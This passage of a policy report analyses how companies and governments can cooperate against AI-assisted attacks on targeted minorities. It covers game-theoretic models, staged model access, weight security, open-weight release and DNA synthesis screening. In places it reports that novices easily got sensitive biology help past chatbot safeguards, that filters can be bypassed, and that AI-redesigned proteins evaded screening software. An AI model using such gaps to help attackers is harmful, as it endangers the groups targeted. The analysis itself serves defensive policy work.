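The drawbacks of a response must include harm to people who turn out to be innocent. If a response would prevent 100 units of harm and its drawbacks amount to one unit, it is worthwhile when the threat is more than 1% likely to be real. If its drawbacks amount to 50 units, the threat must be more than 50% likely. By this standard, the UN had enough evidence in January 1994 to protect Turatsinze and ask for his lists, even if it could not yet conclude that genocide was coming.

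The test should also specify what evidence would clear the actor, and a date for dropping the suspicion if nothing more is found. DeWitt's argument would have failed that requirement.

Hindsight bias could still affect how people judge the test itself. To avoid this, researchers could give assessors files on past threats, including many that came to nothing, with the outcomes removed, and see how well the six questions help them tell those threats from the rest. Civil wars and militias provide enough cases to try this for armed movements. For companies and lone attackers using AI, there are so few known cases that the first version of the test would rest largely on judgement.

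## When do many separate parties manage to act together?

Companies and governments that agree a threat is real may still do too little about it. Common knowledge removes one reason to wait, but acting costs money, and each party may hope somebody else will pay.

Economists call protection from a shared threat a public good, because once it exists everyone benefits, including those who contributed nothing. Suppose ten AI companies can each spend 1 unit on investigating suspicious users and sharing the findings. One company's findings are worth 0.3 to each of the ten, itself included. If all ten share, each receives 3 and spends 1, for a gain of 2. But a company that stops sharing saves 1 and loses only 0.3. This holds whatever the other nine do, so if all ten care only about their own gain, none shares and none gains anything.

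Benefiting without contributing is called free riding. The companies face a prisoners' dilemma, in which each does better by not cooperating, although all would do better if everyone cooperated. Barrett (1999) explains that states fail to reach the better outcome in a single encounter because no authority above them can enforce it. Companies are in a better position, since a government can order them to share.

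### Three kinds of shared protection

Free riding damages some kinds of protection more than others, depending on how the parties' efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer examined this in 1983. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates three cases with city walls.

If a single wall defends a city and its strength depends on the work of all the builders, the city's safety depends on their total effort. Sharing findings about suspicious users is roughly like this, because each report adds to the rest. In Varian's simple model of this case, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work and the others free ride.

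Some shared goods depend only on the best single effort. A vaccine against a deliberately released disease is an example, because one country can develop it and others can copy it. According to a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, a single state may gain enough from such a good to pay for all of it, but its leaders would still rather another country did.

A weakest-link good is a shared benefit whose level depends on the party that contributes least. The protection a wall gives is one example if attackers can climb over its lowest point, because extra height elsewhere doesn't help. Refusing to help an attacker is another, since an attacker turned away by nine AI developers can still get help from a tenth that doesn't refuse.

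Free riding is less tempting with a weakest-link good, because anyone who does less than the others also lowers their own protection. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested all three cases in the laboratory. They found the least free riding with weakest-link goods and the most with best-effort ones, as the theory predicts.

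But weakest-link protection becomes harder to achieve as more parties are involved. Varian shows that when costs differ, extra members tend to make a total-effort system more reliable, because one of them may be able to do the work cheaply. They make a weakest-link system less reliable, because one of them may find the work especially expensive. (Many real tasks are mixtures. If the tenth developer's model is much worse than the others, the nine refusals still hinder the attacker.)

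### Ten developers and one safety check

Suppose ten developers can each pay 1 for a check on dangerous requests, which brings each of them 5 only if all ten adopt it. If *p* is the chance that the other nine all comply, a developer's expected result from joining is:

5*p* − 1

The developer therefore joins only if *p* is above 20%. Because nine developers have to keep their word, each must be much more than 20% reliable. If each is 80% reliable and their failures are independent, the chance that all nine comply is 0.8 to the ninth power, or 13%, so the developer stays out. If each is 85% reliable, the chance is 23%, and the developer joins.

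| Reliability of each other developer | Chance that all nine comply | Expected result of joining |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13% | −0.33 |
| 85% | 23% | +0.16 |
| 95% | 63% | +2.15 |
| 99% | 91% | +3.57 |

Each of the ten developers would gain 4 if all of them complied. But if they think each other 80% reliable, they all stay out, and their distrust then looks justified. Joining is worthwhile only if each developer thinks the others are more than about 84% reliable. That threshold rises to 92% with 20 developers and to more than 98% with 100.

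Inspection can be worth much more than it costs. If an inspector charges each developer 1 and raises each one's chance of complying from 80% to 95%, a developer pays 2 in total, including the cost of complying, and expects 3.15 back. The inspector should start with the developer the others trust least. If eight of the other nine are certain to comply and the last has a 15% chance, the chance that all nine comply is only 15%, even though their average reliability is 91%.

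The assumption of independence also matters. If all nine will comply when the government enforces a certain law, and there is an 80% chance that it will, then the chance that all nine comply is 80%, not the 13% it would be if they decided independently. One common rule can therefore give far more assurance than nine separate promises that are each just as reliable.

Having the developers adopt the check publicly, one after another, may also help. The last developer sees that the other nine have joined and gains 4 by joining too. The ninth can foresee this and so also joins, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. Varian finds that taking turns leads to the best available equilibrium for a weakest-link good. For a total-effort good, it can make things worse, because the first party may do nothing and leave the work to the next. Even with a weakest-link good, going first is safe only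 if every later developer values the protection at more than the check costs.

Airlines face a similar problem, which is the main example in Kunreuther and Heal's *Interdependent Security* (2002). An airline that checks its own passengers' luggage is still exposed to bags transferred from airlines that don't, so it has less reason to pay for checks if it expects others not to. Kunreuther and Heal conclude that in some cases either everyone invests in protection or no one does. For many private industries, Brookings' *Interdependent Security* recommends combining regulation, insurance and third-party inspection.

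### Experiments with a catastrophe threshold

The ten developers know exactly how much protection is enough. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested how people act when they don't know how much is enough. They put 400 students at a German university into groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group bought too few, every member lost about €15.

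Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, neither of which was binding. Half the groups knew that 150 chips would prevent the loss. The other half knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely.

Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 prevented the loss. In each of the two that failed, one player had bought far fewer chips than promised. None of the 20 groups that did not know the threshold succeeded. Sixteen of them had no chance, and the other four had at most a 20% chance. These groups proposed higher targets than the groups that knew the threshold, but bought only about 80 chips on average, roughly half as many. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm, as all ten groups that knew the threshold but not whether they stood to lose €10 or €20 were successful.

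The incentives explain the difference. If the threshold is 150 and everyone else buys 15 chips, a player who buys 14 saves €1 and loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The chip costs its buyer €1 and returns €0.20, of which €0.15 comes from the lower risk and €0.05 is what every chip pays each player. The ten players together gain €2 from the chip, so they are back in a prisoners' dilemma.

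In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) calculated that if the range of possible thresholds was no wider than about 16 chips, players would have a selfish reason to buy their full share, provided the others did too. They then compared five ranges, with ten groups in each.

| Possible threshold | Buyer's own gain from the last €1 chip | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
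|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | None | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed about where the theory predicted, once the last chip was worth less to its buyer than the €1 it cost. The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results, so the two papers seem to share some data and are not fully independent evidence.

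Parties facing a real danger may learn more about it as it approaches. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 240 people played ten rounds in groups of six. The threshold was either $120 or an unknown amount between $0 and $240, and some groups received a better estimate of it halfway through.

Of the groups that knew from the start that the threshold was $120, 90% gave enough to reach it, compared with 30% of the groups that received no warning. A rough warning, which narrowed the range to between $84 and $156, raised this to 40%, and a precise one, which narrowed it to between $108 and $132, raised it to 70%. With only ten groups in each condition, even the rise from 30% to 70% could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups with the precise warning gave the $132, or $22 per member, that would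 have made them completely safe.

### An enemy who adapts

Students playing for €15 are a limited guide to governments and companies, which deal with each other for years and have much more to lose. Cheating is also less certain to be punished when the threat is a hostile actor rather than a climate threshold. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when the threshold is known and the loss is large, "nature herself enforces an agreement", because any country that cheats brings the disaster on itself. A hostile actor may do nothing for years, or may attack through the party that cheated and harm somebody else.

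Heal and Kunreuther (2010), in *In a networked world, no longer controlling our own destinies*, give two examples from aviation of security failures that endangered people far away. The bombs that terrorists sent by air freight in 2010 entered the system at a poorly secured airport in Yemen. Heal and Kunreuther trace the bomb that destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 to an airport in Malta.

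An attacker can also respond to better defences by working harder or changing his method, so the amount of protection needed keeps shifting. The experiments suggest that this would make cooperation harder. But attackers can sometimes be deterred. In Varian's model of one attacker and one defender, the attacker gives up if his ratio of cost to potential gain is higher than the defender's ratio of cost to potential loss. Otherwise, the attacker keeps attacking and the defender has to do everything it can. Someone determined to destroy a people may value success so highly that no affordable defence would make him give up.

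The success rates from the laboratory therefore don't carry over, but the reasoning about incentives probably does. Parties contribute more readily when they can see that their own share is decisive. An agreement can use this by giving each party a specific task that others can check, such as running a given test before releasing a model, even if nobody knows how much protection is enough. All the parties might do the task and still be unsafe, so they would need to revise it as attackers change their methods.

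### When only one group is in danger

In the threshold experiments, everyone in a group lost when the group failed, but an attack on a target group threatens some people far more than others. Suppose that two of the ten developers have many customers in the target group and still gain 5 each from the safety check, while the other eight gain only 0.5 each. The check is worth having because its total benefit of 14 exceeds its total cost of 10. But each of the eight would lose 0.5 by joining even if everyone else were certain to comply, so inspections will not persuade them.

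Laboratory games show the same tendency. When the poorer players also face the greater risk, the richer ones give proportionally less and cooperation collapses. Talking can help when only wealth is unequal. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which rich players who had so far given nothing could pledge to make up for it later, which greatly improved their groups' chances of success. But those rich players also stood to lose if their group failed.

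People outside the target group may be wrong to think they are safe. A weapon may be less selective than its maker believes, software that excludes one minority can exclude another once someone changes a list, and a movement that succeeds may look for a new enemy. But sometimes outsiders really are safe, and they may even benefit if the victims no longer compete with them for jobs and homes. Appeals to self-interest will not work on these outsiders, so protection has to rest on law or on concern for the victims.

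### Guarantees, payments and penalties

In a mutual guarantee, the parties promise to defend whichever of them is attacked. Suppose that ten communities each expect a 10% chance of being the target if an attack comes, and that a joint defence would cost each of them 1 and save the target 30. Each community then expects the defence to save it 3, which is more than its cost of 1. But once they know who the target is, the other nine gain nothing from the defence and would rather keep their money.

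They therefore have to agree before they know who will be targeted, and make it expensive to back out. For example, each could pay a deposit of 2 and lose it if it later refused to contribute 1. But a community that put its own risk at 1% would value the guarantee at only 0.3 and would not sign. So the safest communities are the hardest to recruit, and they may also be the most powerful.

Side payments can win over parties that have little at stake. If the two exposed developers give each of the other eight 0.6, each of the eight gains 0.1 from joining and each of the two still gains 1.6. This assumes the people under threat have money. The Yazidis of Sinjar could hardly have paid an army to stay, so a sympathetic government or an international fund would have to pay on behalf of groups like them. Payments also encourage parties to exaggerate their reluctance, and it is unjust to make a minority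 pay others not to endanger it.

A penalty for staying out avoids that injustice. If a developer that doesn't join loses 0.5 in fines or lost business, it will join whenever *p* is above 10%, so the 13% chance in the original example is enough. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and restricts trade with countries outside the treaty. Somebody has to be willing to impose such a penalty, and parties that trade heavily with the outsider may be unwilling.

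Courts can also impose penalties. Varian shows that for a weakest-link good, making parties pay for any harm that occurs is not generally enough. A court does better to set a standard of care and charge only those who fall below it. The standard also gives everyone the same level to aim for, which helps them avoid settling on a lower one.

Reciprocity can work without a court, but only if the parties meet again. In the example of the ten companies that share findings, a company that stops sharing gains 0.7 in that round, but loses 2 in every later round if the others then stop too. Sharing is therefore in its interest if the chance of each further round is above about 26%. However, the other companies must be able to tell that it has stopped, and their retaliation would leave the target group less protected, even though that group's members had cheated nobody.

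### Agreed triggers

A trigger is a condition that the parties agree in advance will oblige them to act once it is met. For example, developers might agree to suspend a service within a day of two independent laboratories confirming that it gives beginners a specified amount of help with a weapon. Without a trigger, each developer has to decide when the danger is serious enough to act and guess what the others will decide.

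The threshold experiments give some indirect support for making triggers precise. They tested uncertainty about how much effort was needed, not about when to act, but a vague trigger creates a similar temptation. If the agreement only mentions "a serious threat", any party can say that the moment hasn't come, and expect others to say so too. An early trigger for a small step may also help. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment in which requiring groups to reach an intermediate target halfway through modestly improved their chances of reaching the final one.

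An attacker who knows the trigger can try to stay just below it. The parties could keep the exact level secret, or add a second trigger for several weaker signs that occur together. Someone could also fake evidence to get a rival company or an innocent movement shut down. An independent body should therefore check the evidence, and any automatic response should be easy to reverse.

### When one party acts against the judgement of the rest

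Too much action can be as dangerous as too little. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, consider cases in which any one of several well-meaning parties can act for all of them. Imagine that some laboratories have each made a discovery that could help an attacker, and must decide whether to publish it. If each has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking that publication would do more good than harm, the chance that at least one of *N* laboratories publishes is:

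1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

In the paper's numerical example, a single party has about a 16% chance of making the mistake. The chance that at least one party makes it rises to about 50% with four parties and 82% with ten. This can happen even if nobody is reckless or selfish, because the most optimistic party makes the decision.

A rule that lets any party act alone will permit some harmful responses to a threat. The opposite problem arises when any party can block the others, as with a treaty that every signatory must ratify. The most pessimistic party then decides for the group and will block some useful responses.

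Bostrom and colleagues recommend that the parties share their evidence and, if they still disagree, follow a group decision or existing laws. A party that cannot consult the others should be more cautious than if it alone could act. It should ask what it would believe if all the others had looked at the same question and decided against acting.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who defied the consensus have often done great good, such as Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape. The essay also quotes the published version of *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), which concedes that it is not at all clear that following a principle of conformity throughout history would have had good results on balance.

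The objection is especially strong when one group is the target. The model assumes that everyone wants the common good and disagrees only because of honest mistakes. Schindler disagreed with the people around him about whether Jews should live, and he had no reason to defer to them.

How far one party should defer to the others depends on how much harm its action would do if it were mistaken, and whether the action can be undone. Someone who hides a family from a militia does little harm if the danger turns out to be exaggerated. But a laboratory that publishes a dangerous discovery cannot take it back, and a security company that publicly accuses a harmless religious movement may get the movement's members attacked. Publications and accusations like these should need the agreement of others, although a company that fears an attack can still take its evidence privately to someone able to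 check it.

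## Which barriers can be raised in advance, and how well do they work?

Some barriers against AI-assisted attacks work even when nobody has identified the attacker. This is useful because companies can rarely pick out a dangerous user and governments often recognise a threat late. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) sort such measures by where they interrupt a chain of events in which a developer creates an AI capability, the capability spreads to users, somebody uses it dangerously, that use does some initial harm, and wider damage follows.

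The first barriers change what AI can do or who can get it. Bernardi and colleagues call the later ones adaptation, because they change society on the assumption that AI will spread. Avoidance makes a dangerous use harder, defence makes it less likely to cause harm, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. Suppose somebody uses AI agents to flood a town council with false hygiene complaints about a halal butcher. The council could make complainants prove that they live locally (avoidance), inspect the shop before suspending its licence (defence), and compensate the butcher for lost business if the suspension was wrong (remedy).

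Adaptation becomes more important as AI gets cheaper to build. Training GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Governments cannot supervise a growing number of small developers, and Bernardi and colleagues think it would be undesirable to try. But they only classify adaptation measures and don't claim that their examples would work, so each measure needs its own evidence.

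### Safeguards and identity checks

Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that check users' messages and the model's answers. These measures stop people who give up easily but work less well against persistent ones. Nearly 90% of the novices in Zhang's biology study had little difficulty getting sensitive information, and leading chatbots helped with attack planning in both the terrorism benchmark and the GAO's tests. Some developers also leave safeguards out because these can make a product worse.

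Stricter filters would also turn away nursing students and vaccine researchers with innocent questions about viruses. Identity checks avoid part of this problem because the developer can consider the person as well as the question. The developer offers its general model to everyone, but opens the most sensitive functions only to people who can show who they are and why they need them. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) describes one such proposal for biology, "Know Your Scientist", as promising but at an early stage. The proposal borrows from the rules that banks follow against money laundering.

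Such checks would also make monitoring far more practical. Suppose 50,000 verified specialists can use a model's most sensitive biology functions. The detector in the earlier chatbot example, which wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless users, would raise about 50 false alarms instead of 1.2 million. Trained staff could investigate 50 cases properly, and they would already know where each person worked.

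But an identity check does not reveal intentions, so a scientist with a real post can pass it and still mean harm. A verified user can relay answers to somebody else, as Boko Haram's specialist units did for its fighters. Checks also turn away honest people who lack the right papers, such as refugees. Under Kenya's identity scheme, minorities were especially likely to lack documents, so a careless check could further exclude the people it is meant to protect.

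### Staged access

In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to a few users and widens access gradually. The delay gives other people time to prepare and lets the developer see how the first users behave. Anthropic follows a similar principle with a pair of Claude models, one of which has extra safeguards for general use.

The delay created by staged access is most valuable when defenders can use the model before attackers get anything as good. In computer security, defenders can use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. The same head start is worth less in biology, because a vaccine usually takes many months to develop and test, while a company can send out a software patch within days. It is hard to say how much harm staged access has prevented, because we can't observe the attacks that a faster release would have made possible.

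Staged access delays a model's general release, so the developer loses sales, and a competitor may release an equally capable model to everyone in the meantime. It therefore works best when all the leading developers do it, or when the developer using it is well ahead of the others.

### Keeping control of the weights

Refusals and identity checks depend on the developer keeping control of the model's weights (its trained parameters). Someone with a stolen copy does not need an account. In 2023, a week after Meta began giving its Llama model to researchers on request, someone with access leaked it online. This shows that a developer has to trust everyone who receives a copy.

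RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) describes 38 ways to steal a model's weights and five levels of security, from one that should stop amateurs to one that might stop the most capable states. Most independent actors are far weaker than a state, so a company can probably keep a small cell out without reaching the highest level. However, if better-equipped thieves steal the weights and publish them, the cell can download them.

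Protection against outsiders also does little to stop an engineer who already has access. A company can limit how many people can copy the weights and require two of them to approve any transfer. The same rule could apply to changes in a chatbot's standing instructions, which one person at xAI apparently rewrote alone. Outsiders know little about how well companies do this, because companies have good reason to keep the details secret and a careful thief might leave no sign.

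### Warnings between developers

An attacker who finds a weakness in one company's model will probably try it on others. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. If one member finds a kind of request that gets past its filters, the others can fix theirs before the method spreads.

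The exchanges are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how often they have helped. The forum is also voluntary, with no legal power to make a member admit an embarrassing failure, and a developer outside it may hear nothing.

Companies can share information about models more easily than information about people. If one company bans a user for planning violence and tells nobody, the user can move to a competitor. But if it shares the user's name and the user was only writing a novel, the novelist could lose access to every major AI service at once, and the company may have broken privacy law. Sellers of synthetic DNA face a similar difficulty with suspicious orders. Zakaria and colleagues support legally protected channels through which those sellers could share anonymised data on the orders they reject. AI developers could use similar channels to share patterns of misuse that don't identify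 anyone.

### Models that nobody can withdraw

None of this helps much once a capable model has open weights, because its developer can no longer monitor or recall it.

Estimates from 2026 put open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones overall. On cyber tasks, two leading Chinese open-weight models trailed by four to seven months. There may therefore be very little time to pass a law or equip a hospital after a company releases a closed model that gives real help with an attack. If that model comes out in January, anyone may be able to download a comparable one by May, or between May and August if the help is with hacking.

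The estimates rest on tests, and an open-weight model that does well on a test may still be worse at a long project in which things go wrong. The lag in the one skill that matters to an attacker may also be much longer or shorter than the average. The largest models need expensive hardware, though people can rent it. Preparation might begin months before a model's release if developers told governments and hospitals what it could do as soon as they found out from their own tests.

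Bernardi and colleagues also point out that open weights encourage innovation, stop a few companies from holding all the power over AI, and let outside researchers examine a model. People who fear exclusion have particular reason to value openness, because if a few closed models were used everywhere, their owners and insiders could use them to shut out a minority. With an open-weight model, researchers could look for bias against the minority without anyone's permission, and the minority's organisations could run a version they trusted.

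People have also used open-weight models to make sexual images of children, and of real people without their consent. A developer that releases weights has to judge correctly both what the model can do now and what it could do after users retrain it or connect it to new tools.

For most models, the case for openness seems stronger, since nearly all users are harmless and the alternative concentrates power in a few companies. It is much weaker for a model that gives beginners substantial help with a weapon of mass destruction, because a mistaken release cannot be reversed. The developer of such a model could hold back the weights until defences had caught up, or remove the dangerous knowledge before publishing it. According to Bernardi and colleagues, such removal is harder to undo than some other safeguards.

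Such restraint is not much use unless it extends across borders. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* points out that China's AI industry is more open than America's, which makes it harder to govern through safeguards on models. It recommends a barrier at DNA synthesis, the step where the physical DNA is made, because every AI-designed pathogen has to pass through it.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

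A laboratory can order DNA from a company that makes it to a specified sequence. Researchers use such DNA to develop vaccines and medicines, but someone could also try to order part of a dangerous virus. To screen for this, the company checks the order and the customer before shipping the DNA. Screening works regardless of which AI model, if any, the customer used.

In the earlier example of a five-step plan, AI raised the chance of success at each step from 30% to 60%, and the overall chance from 0.24% to 7.8%. If a supplier's refusal cut the chance of success at one step to 6%, the overall chance would fall to about 0.8%. A strong barrier at one unavoidable step can therefore undo much of the help AI gives with the rest.

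In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes from inside the industry how suppliers screen DNA orders. The supplier compares the order with sequences associated with pathogens and toxins. If something matches, it looks into the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* explains that British guidance goes into more detail about customers, who should say in advance if an order contains a sequence of concern. Suppliers should verify every customer's identity and ask them to update their information every 18 months. For some organisms, suppliers must also see proof that the customer is legally allowed to have the sequence.

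Many suppliers have voluntarily screened orders for years under a common protocol from the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group. Gammack calls this largely an honour system. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may win customers. Everyone's safety therefore depends heavily on the least careful supplier.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new DNA screening policy to replace a 2024 framework that relied on suppliers' own declarations. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. They must also use screening software that the National Institute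 of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, has tested. The policy also covers purchases of new benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside a laboratory. These machines must refuse any job that an approved screener has not authorised.

Researchers who break the policy's rules can immediately lose their federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university. But the policy does not bind laboratories, companies or individuals without federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens is not federally funded.

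| Place | Measure | Who must comply | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National screening policy | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and suppliers who want their custom | Issued in November 2026, fully in force from October 2027 |
| United States | Senate bill S. 3741 | Suppliers of synthetic genes, whoever their customers are | Before Congress |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance | Nobody, as it is voluntary | Published in October 2024 |
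| European Union | Biotech Act | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 |

The Senate bill would direct the commerce secretary to require screening of orders and customers, as Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* reports. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. NTI, a non-profit that campaigns for wider screening, wants lawmakers to merge it with a similar House bill and pass the combined bill early in the next Congress.

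The EU proposal is the strictest of these measures. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that national authorities would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5% of their worldwide annual revenue. The proposal would also create an advisory group to watch for new risks, including those from AI models used in biology, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. But it is only one part of a large law on the competitiveness of European biotechnology, and full negotiations had not yet begun in mid-2026, according to Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap*.

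These timetables are slow compared with the spread of AI. The American policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, nearly three times the four-month lag of open-weight models. Governments therefore need to start writing the rules before an AI model is found to be dangerous.

### How well does DNA screening work?

The policy is sound, but companies have applied it unevenly. Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have a screening system that outsiders can identify. Others may screen without advertising it, but in many countries they are not required to. Screening can also fail. In one red-team test, in which researchers acted as attackers, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped material that screening was supposed to stop.

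AI is making screening more difficult. Most screening software looks for similarity to known threats, and AI can design sequences that are less like anything in nature. A study in the journal *Science* in October 2025 found that some AI-redesigned proteins could get past the software in computer tests. The study did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and the companies sent out fixes before it appeared, as Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports. Fixing weaknesses before they are published is how the system should work, but it requires continued funding. The American policy gives NIST the job of testing software and suppliers "subject to the availability of funding".

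*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a Chinese newspaper article, reports specialists' comments to *Science* on the new policy. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes that suppliers will now screen all their customers, which would make things harder for a skilled person acting alone.

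The rules could still reach well beyond America. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. Foreign suppliers that want this business would have to screen orders, so a law covering the whole American market might reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders. China has about a third of the world's suppliers and no national screening rules, though some of its largest companies belong to the industry consortium.

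In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined Nobel laureates and leaders of American DNA companies in signing an open letter calling for mandatory screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). AI companies have an interest in such a requirement because the burden falls mainly on the companies that make DNA. Large DNA companies may also gain if small competitors struggle with the cost of compliance. These interests don't make the proposal wrong, but governments should not accept it as a substitute for safeguards on AI models.

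Sentinel Bio, which funds work in this field, sets targets for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026). It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, while legitimate scientists can still buy DNA cheaply and easily. Even if the industry meets these targets, some suppliers will not screen. Screening also does not prevent attacks with guns or vehicles, or the use of software to shut a minority out of housing.

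### Protection against many kinds of attack

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that DNA screening is only one of many tools, and called for more spending on vaccines and on preparing hospitals. These would help whether a pandemic began naturally or somebody started it, and they don't depend on guessing an attacker's plan.

Public health agencies can look for signs of unusual illness in hospital records, laboratory tests and sewage samples. Suppose the number of people infected with a new disease doubles every three days, and doctors would normally notice it at 1,000 infections. An agency that notices it nine days earlier would find only 125 infections and have far fewer contacts to trace. The benefit is smaller if nobody has the authority or staff to act on the result.

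Surveillance helps only after someone is ill, and hospitals cannot build up their stocks in the week after an attack, so remedies have to be ready beforehand. In 2001, letters containing anthrax infected 22 people in the United States and killed five. About 32,000 people took preventive antibiotics, and cleaning postal buildings cost more than $200 million. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so a contagious disease could require the same response on a far larger scale.

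Respirators, which are close-fitting masks that filter the air, can help before anyone knows what the disease is. A mask that meets the American N95 standard filters at least 95% of test particles in a laboratory, but it protects less if it fits badly. Hospitals can also run out, so governments and employers need to buy enough in advance and replace old stock. This spending is easy to cut in years without an outbreak.

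A targeted group may benefit least from these measures. If its members live far from a clinic or are afraid of officials, an outbreak among them may go unnoticed for longer. Health services can work through local organisations that the group trusts. They should also keep medical records from immigration officers and police, because people may otherwise avoid the tests that would protect them.

Threatened communities also need protection against ordinary violence, which is still much more common than exotic attacks. On 9 October 2019, an antisemitic gunman tried to enter a synagogue in Halle, Germany, where about 50 people were marking Yom Kippur. The locked door kept him out and saved the people inside, but he then shot dead a woman in the street and a man in a nearby kebab shop. The United States and Britain both give grants to help pay for security at places of worship.

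An attacker who has to find a group's members will look for lists. In March 1943 the Dutch resistance attacked Amsterdam's population registry because its records helped the German occupiers find Jews, but most of the records survived. Organisations can reduce this danger by recording religion or ethnicity only when they have a good reason, and by limiting who can search their records. But researchers need some of the same data to find out whether a bank is turning away one community. A small survey with strict controls may be enough for that, and is much less useful to an attacker than a complete register.

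A guaranteed alternative is often the most useful remedy for people shut out by software. EU law, for instance, entitles legal residents to a basic payment account, so a wrong decision by one bank need not leave someone unable to receive wages. A right of appeal to a human also helps, provided that person looks at the evidence rather than repeating the software's answer.

### When barriers fail together

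Zakaria and colleagues compare layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but something that passes through a hole in one will usually hit the next, provided the holes are in different places.

Suppose an attacker must get past four barriers, such as a model's safeguards, a customer check, a DNA screen and a laboratory's own security, and each fails to stop 20% of attempts. If the barriers fail independently, the chance of getting past all four is 0.16% (0.2⁴).

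Now suppose that 5% of attempts defeat all four barriers for the same reason. Perhaps the attacker has a real post at a respected institute, and everyone checking him gives that too much weight. Each barrier still misses 20% of attempts in total, so it must miss about 15.8% of the rest. The chance of getting through becomes:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158⁴ ≈ 5.1%

| Barriers | Attempts that succeed, per 1,000 |
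|---|---|
| One barrier | 200 |
| Four that fail independently | 1.6 |
| Four with a shared weakness | 51 |
| Five with the same shared weakness | 50 |
| Four with a shared weakness, plus one without it that stops only half of attempts | 25 |

The shared weakness makes success about 32 times as likely. Adding a fifth barrier of the same kind reduces the danger by almost nothing, but adding a mediocre one without that weakness halves it. Against someone with trusted credentials, such a barrier might be a colleague who notices that his work doesn't match his stated project and knows whom to tell.

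The numbers are invented, but the red-team test of DNA suppliers hints at the same problem. Thirteen of the suppliers belonged to the industry consortium and followed its common protocol, and 12 of those 13 shipped the material. A shared standard improves the worst companies, but it can also cause all of them to miss the same threats.

An inspector who tested each barrier separately would find that every barrier in the example misses 20% of attempts, whether the true chance of getting past all four is 0.16% or 5.1%. To tell the difference, inspectors have to send the same test cases through all four barriers and check whether those that get past the first also get past the others.

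## Who would respond once a threat was recognised, and with what limits on their power?

Suppose an AI company in California discovers that a movement in one country is using the company's AI agents to compile the home addresses of a religious minority in another, and that members of the movement have been discussing an attack. The company can close their accounts, but it can't search a house, arrest anyone or move 3,000 families to safety. Other organisations can do some of these things, but each has its own territory, rules of evidence and reasons to hesitate.

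### Police, intelligence services and companies

Police have the strongest powers over a private attacker. They can search his home, seize his computers and arrest him, but only within their own country. Interpol circulates alerts between national forces but has no officers who can make arrests. Getting evidence from abroad is also slow. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama found that foreign requests for online records held in the United States took about ten months on average. In an emergency, American companies are allowed to hand over information much faster, if they choose to.

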